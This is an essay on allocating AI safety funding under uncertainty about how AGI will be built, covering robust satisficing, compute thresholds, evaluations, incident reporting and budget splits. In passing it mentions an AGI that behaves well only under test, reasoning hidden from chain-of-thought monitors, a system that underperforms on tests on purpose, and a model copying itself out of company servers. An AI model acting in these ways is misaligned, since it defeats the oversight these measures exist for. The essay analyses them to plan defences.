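Analysts who use RDM often recommend a rule called *robust satisficing*. To satisfice is to accept something good enough instead of looking for the best. A person following the rule decides what outcome would be good enough, then picks the option that produces it under the widest set of circumstances (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, *What Makes A Good Decision?*, 2011).

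The philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, give robust satisficing a qualified defence. They too picture a person's range of credences as a committee. They object that E-admissibility permits a grant that only one member thinks best, and that the cautious rule follows the most pessimistic member, however many others disagree. Robust satisficing instead favours the grant that the largest part of the committee finds good enough.

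Their reason for asking what is good enough, rather than what is best, comes from elections. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a carbon tax combined with subsidies for clean technology, and 40% prefer the tax alone. If people vote for their favourite, the combination wins. But if a second version with larger subsidies is added, the combination's supporters may split evenly between the two versions, and the tax alone wins with 40%. Under approval voting, people vote for every option they find acceptable. Most supporters of one combination would presumably vote for the other too, so adding the second version wouldn't make the tax alone win. Funders need the same protection, because an applicant can easily turn one proposal into several similar ones.

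The standard for what is good enough must be fixed if new proposals are not to change which old ones pass. Analysts who use robust decision making (RDM) usually set the standard by regret, which is how far a proposal falls short of the best available one, so a new proposal can change the results for old ones. Mogensen and Thorstad reject this, partly because whether an outcome is a catastrophe doesn't depend on what the alternatives were. If a runaway greenhouse effect made the Earth uninhabitable, people would still call it a catastrophe after learning that it had already become unavoidable.

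They also raise the serious objection that the rule may depend on hidden probabilities. To say that a *larger part* of the committee accepts a grant, someone has to weight the members. If the weights are the chances that each member is right, they combine into a single credence. Three equally weighted members with credences of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 in scaling give 0.5, the kind of figure that premise 2 rules out. Mogensen and Thorstad answer that no member has to be right, since the correct response to incomplete evidence may be the whole range of credences. They aren't sure how many people this will persuade. They also find the objection harder to answer when analysts count futures instead of credences, as RDM analysts usually do, because exactly one of the futures will happen.

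A related problem is that the count depends on which futures someone lists. The government's plan worked in six of eight classes, or 75%. Asking whether the AGI behaves well only while people are testing it doubles the number of classes to 16. The plan fails in the four where the AGI arrives suddenly and needs little computing power, and in the two where it arrives gradually, has unreadable aims and behaves well only under test. It therefore works in ten of 16, or 62.5%, although neither the plan nor anyone's knowledge of AGI has changed.

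A funder shouldn't read six out of eight as a 75% chance of success, or rank plans by small differences in such counts. The list of failures is more useful, because the funder can use it to decide what to fix and what to watch for. The developers of RDM have sometimes been similarly modest, claiming only that the method reduces a complicated problem to a few trade-offs and leaves the choice to people. The method dates only from about 2000, so it doesn't yet have a long-run record of success.

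### What real measures assume

RDM builds on an older technique, assumption-based planning, in which planners look for the assumptions that would make a plan fail if they were false. The same search shows how much real safety measures depend on a theory of AGI.

Legal thresholds based on training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model, depend heavily on how AGI is built. Under the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A Californian law signed in September 2025 covers models trained with more than 10^26. President Biden's 2023 order used the same figure for reports to the federal government, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

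These thresholds suit the theory that AGI will come from very large training runs. An AGI that learned as efficiently as a person could fall below them. Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated in 2020 that 10^15 operations a second would probably be enough to match the human brain. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so thirty years of learning at that speed would take about 10^24 operations, a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the Californian one. The estimate is very rough, and a figure a hundred times higher would put this AGI above the European threshold. A brain emulation might avoid the thresholds because its builders would scan a brain instead of training a model, though a register of large data centres could still cover it. Sutton's agent would keep learning after its release and might cross a threshold when it was already in wide use.

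Researchers can also watch for trouble by reading the reasoning that many language models write before they answer. This works only if the system reasons in words and those words reflect how it reaches its decisions. LeCun's planner would leave no text to read, and language models could also come to do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Still, reading the reasoning takes little effort, and current methods are a realistic enough route to AGI to justify doing it for as long as it works.

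Testing what a system can do requires much less theory, because testers don't need to know how it works inside. Sarma and colleagues point out that a model able to help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, so the tests have to come before release. They add that leading benchmarks often stop being difficult within two years, so someone has to keep writing new ones. Testing works only if a system shows its abilities in time. It would help little if Byrnes is right that a brain-like design will look unimpressive until most of the difficult research is over, and it would fail against a system that did badly on purpose.

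Outside evaluators who work inside a company can see things that no public test reveals, such as how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR had access to some of Anthropic's internal data for "Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026" (November 2026), which estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Inside evaluators can work with any AI design, but only if they are at the organization developing it. Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI would get no advance warning if a small academic group discovered how the cortex learns and published the method.

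Incident reporting depends on small accidents happening before large ones. In Bouchard's Scenario A, which has a hard takeoff, the first serious incident might also be the last. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes useful precedents from other fields. International health rules oblige governments to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard classification for nuclear incidents, so officials don't have to argue about terms during a crisis. AI incidents are harder to classify. No existing company policy clearly covers Mengesha's example of a model that copies itself out of a company's computers but then fails to improve itself.

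Emergency plans probably depend least on how AGI is built. Mengesha thinks companies and governments have neglected these plans because they concentrate on preventing accidents, and proposes a public registry to correct this. An independent panel would write scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, power grid operators and government agencies would then each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority in charge would check the plans for gaps and conflicts.

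The registry is meant to build trust as well as help with planning. Mengesha cites experiments in which a group has to contribute enough to avert a disaster. When the players don't know how much is enough, each doubts that the others will do their part, and contributions collapse even among people who understand the stakes and would prefer to cooperate. Companies also have little reason to pay for preparedness, since they would bear the cost and everyone would share the benefit. Preparedness is therefore a better use of a foundation's money than work that companies would do anyway.

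An emergency plan fails if the AGI acts before anyone notices, or if it can run on ordinary computers anywhere, leaving nothing in particular to switch off. Officials with the power to shut down data centres could also misuse it. Mengesha accepts that, for risks to human survival, prevention is still worth more than preparing to respond.

Bouchard's objection to acting early applies even to measures like these. She wrote that the companies that will make the robots of 2050 probably don't exist yet, and that a later government could easily repeal a law passed now. This is a good argument against writing detailed rules for today's companies. It is weaker against training people to test systems and manage emergencies, because those people can move to new companies and new machines. Sarma and colleagues think that technical expertise, the ability to evaluate systems, ways of tracking progress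 and forums for international coordination would be valuable whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through a fundamentally different paradigm. They assert this more than they demonstrate it, but none of the four depends on a particular design.

### Alignment research with fewer assumptions

Robustness is harder to achieve in alignment research, which aims to change how a machine behaves. In *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, Worley (2018) proposes that researchers make as few assumptions as possible and choose the unavoidable ones to reduce the risk of trusting a method that fails. Worley argues that AGI will probably turn out either extremely well or catastrophically, so it is better to delay the benefits by rejecting a method that would have worked than to risk catastrophe by trusting one that doesn't.

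One reason to prefer methods that rely on few assumptions is arithmetical. If a method relies on five independent assumptions, each with a credence of 0.8, the chance that all five hold is about 0.33. With two such assumptions, it is 0.64.

Worley's main example concerns ethics. An AGI that serves many people has to settle conflicts between their wishes, and its designers might assume that it can do so by discovering objective moral facts. Suppose there are no such facts, but the AGI has adopted the Golden Rule as one. Alice wants cake and wants nobody else to have any, and Bob feels the same about pie. The AGI might conclude that since Alice doesn't want others to eat cake, she shouldn't eat it either, and that Bob shouldn't eat pie for the same reason. Both would then go without dessert, although their wishes never conflicted. Worley thinks it safer to design an AGI that stays uncertain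 about moral facts, because it can use any it finds without depending on their existence.

The idea extends easily to rival designs, though Worley doesn't apply it to them. Learning from human preferences, for example, assumes much less about the machine than a method for editing one kind of neural network does. But a method that assumes little may still be too weak, as when people compare two answers and prefer the wrong one.

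The weak point in the proposal is its claim that rejecting a workable method does comparatively little harm. That is true if everybody waits until a better one is ready. But if a rival company is going to build AGI next year regardless, researchers who reject the only workable method may leave the world with none. Worley's rule is therefore better advice for a company deciding whether a system is safe to release than for a funder deciding which research to support, since a funder can pay for work on a method with doubtful assumptions without trusting it.

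### Dividing a budget

A funder still has reason to bet on particular theories, because a measure made for one kind of machine may do far more good than a general one if that machine arrives. But giving every theory an equal share of the money is a poor way to bet. The shares, like equal credences, depend on how somebody divided up the list of theories, and theories nobody has thought of get nothing. Equal shares also don't reflect how much useful work there is to fund, which is a great deal for language models and very little for human brain emulations. With a thousand theories, a budget of $10 million comes to $10,000 each, too little to employ anybody for long.

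It is better to start from how much good each kind of work might do. Suppose a funder has 100 units of money to divide between safety research on current methods and robust measures. In both, four times the money does twice as much good. Spending x on the research is worth 10√x if current methods lead to AGI and nothing otherwise. Spending the rest on robust measures is worth 3√(100 − x) in either case. If p is the funder's credence in current methods, the expected value is

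10p√x + 3√(100 − x)

and the best share for robust measures is 9/(9 + 100p²). The earlier range for p was 0.18 to 0.8. Over that range the best share falls from 74% to 12%, which seems to leave the funder with no guidance. But the funder can also ask how much a given division would lose if p were different. The table shows each policy's expected value as a percentage of the best possible.

| Policy | p = 0.18 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.8 |
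|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on current methods | 51% | 71% | 94% |
| Half on each | 97% | 100% | 91% |
| Everything on robust measures | 86% | 71% | 35% |

A funder who splits the money in half gets at least 91% of the best possible result for any credence in the range, so they don't have to defend an exact one. The numbers are invented, and they affect this result somewhat. If robust measures were worth 1 instead of 3, an even split could get as little as 79%. The result also assumes that robust measures work equally well in either case, so it is important to look for theories under which they fail.

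Part of the money for bets should go to the less likely designs. A funder can move money in a few weeks, but training an expert on brain-like AGI takes longer. A small grant that keeps a few people like Byrnes at work is therefore worth more than its immediate results, because they can expand the work if the design they study begins to succeed.

A funder should also need more evidence for a measure that costs more or could do more harm. Bouchard accepted something like this in another comment, where she allowed that weak arguments could justify spending a little on a very unlikely catastrophe but complained that people were using them to support a worldwide moratorium on AI research. An incident-reporting system is much closer to the small expense than to the moratorium, and people can reverse it if it proves useless.

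### Signs that should move the money

In their review, Sarma and colleagues compare preparing for AGI with defence planning. Officials prepare for a war over Taiwan without agreeing on how likely it is, because it is plausible and the consequences would be enormous. They recommend treating AGI in the same way, with plans for several scenarios and a list of observable signs that would make decision makers reconsider. Their examples of such signs include AI systems that complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, and systems that automate more than half of AI research.

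The right sign to act on depends on the decision. Security measures should be based on what a model can do, since waiting until it is widely used would be too late. Help for people who lose their jobs can be based on actual unemployment and wages, though governments need years to set up the programmes to deliver it.

Sarma and colleagues warn against using such signs to trigger a response automatically. AI systems have passed professional exams and beaten tests that were meant to last for years, but no single milestone has changed policy much. Early in 2026 the review still described the best models as well below expert level on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the revised version of its Tier 4 problems, according to QbitAI's "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!" (September 2026). A funder who reviewed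 its grants once a year could easily have missed the whole change.

Mengesha wants firmer commitments, and suggests that companies might post a bond that they lose if they fail to act when their own declared trigger occurs. Mengesha warns that false alarms destroy trust and create pressure to relax the rules, while missed alarms let harm build up unnoticed. Mengesha also warns that without steady funding, monitoring turns into an occasional check that gives no warning. For a funder, the sensible compromise is to commit in advance to a review within a few weeks of each sign, and to a provisional budget change that takes effect unless the review finds a reason against it.

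Sarma and colleagues expect the best evidence for choosing between current methods and everything else to come from training runs that cost $10 billion or more. They would look in particular at whether the resulting models do well on problems unlike those they trained on. If the models do, and also succeed at work that no computer can check, the funder should put more into safety research on current methods. In the example above, raising p from 0.3 to 0.5 cuts the best share for robust measures from 50% to 26%. If the runs bring little improvement on new kinds of problem, the funder should move money away from that research.

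Faster AI research is evidence about when AGI will arrive more than about how it will be built, so it favours work that people can finish soon, such as new tests and emergency plans, over projects that take ten years to produce results. METR's estimate for Anthropic is a good reason to start that shift now.

The most urgent sign would be a system of another design, such as LeCun's planner or a brain-like learner, doing intellectual work that language models can't. If Byrnes's guess is right, people would then have two years or less to prepare. A funder should decide before this sign appears which researchers to call and how much money to offer them.
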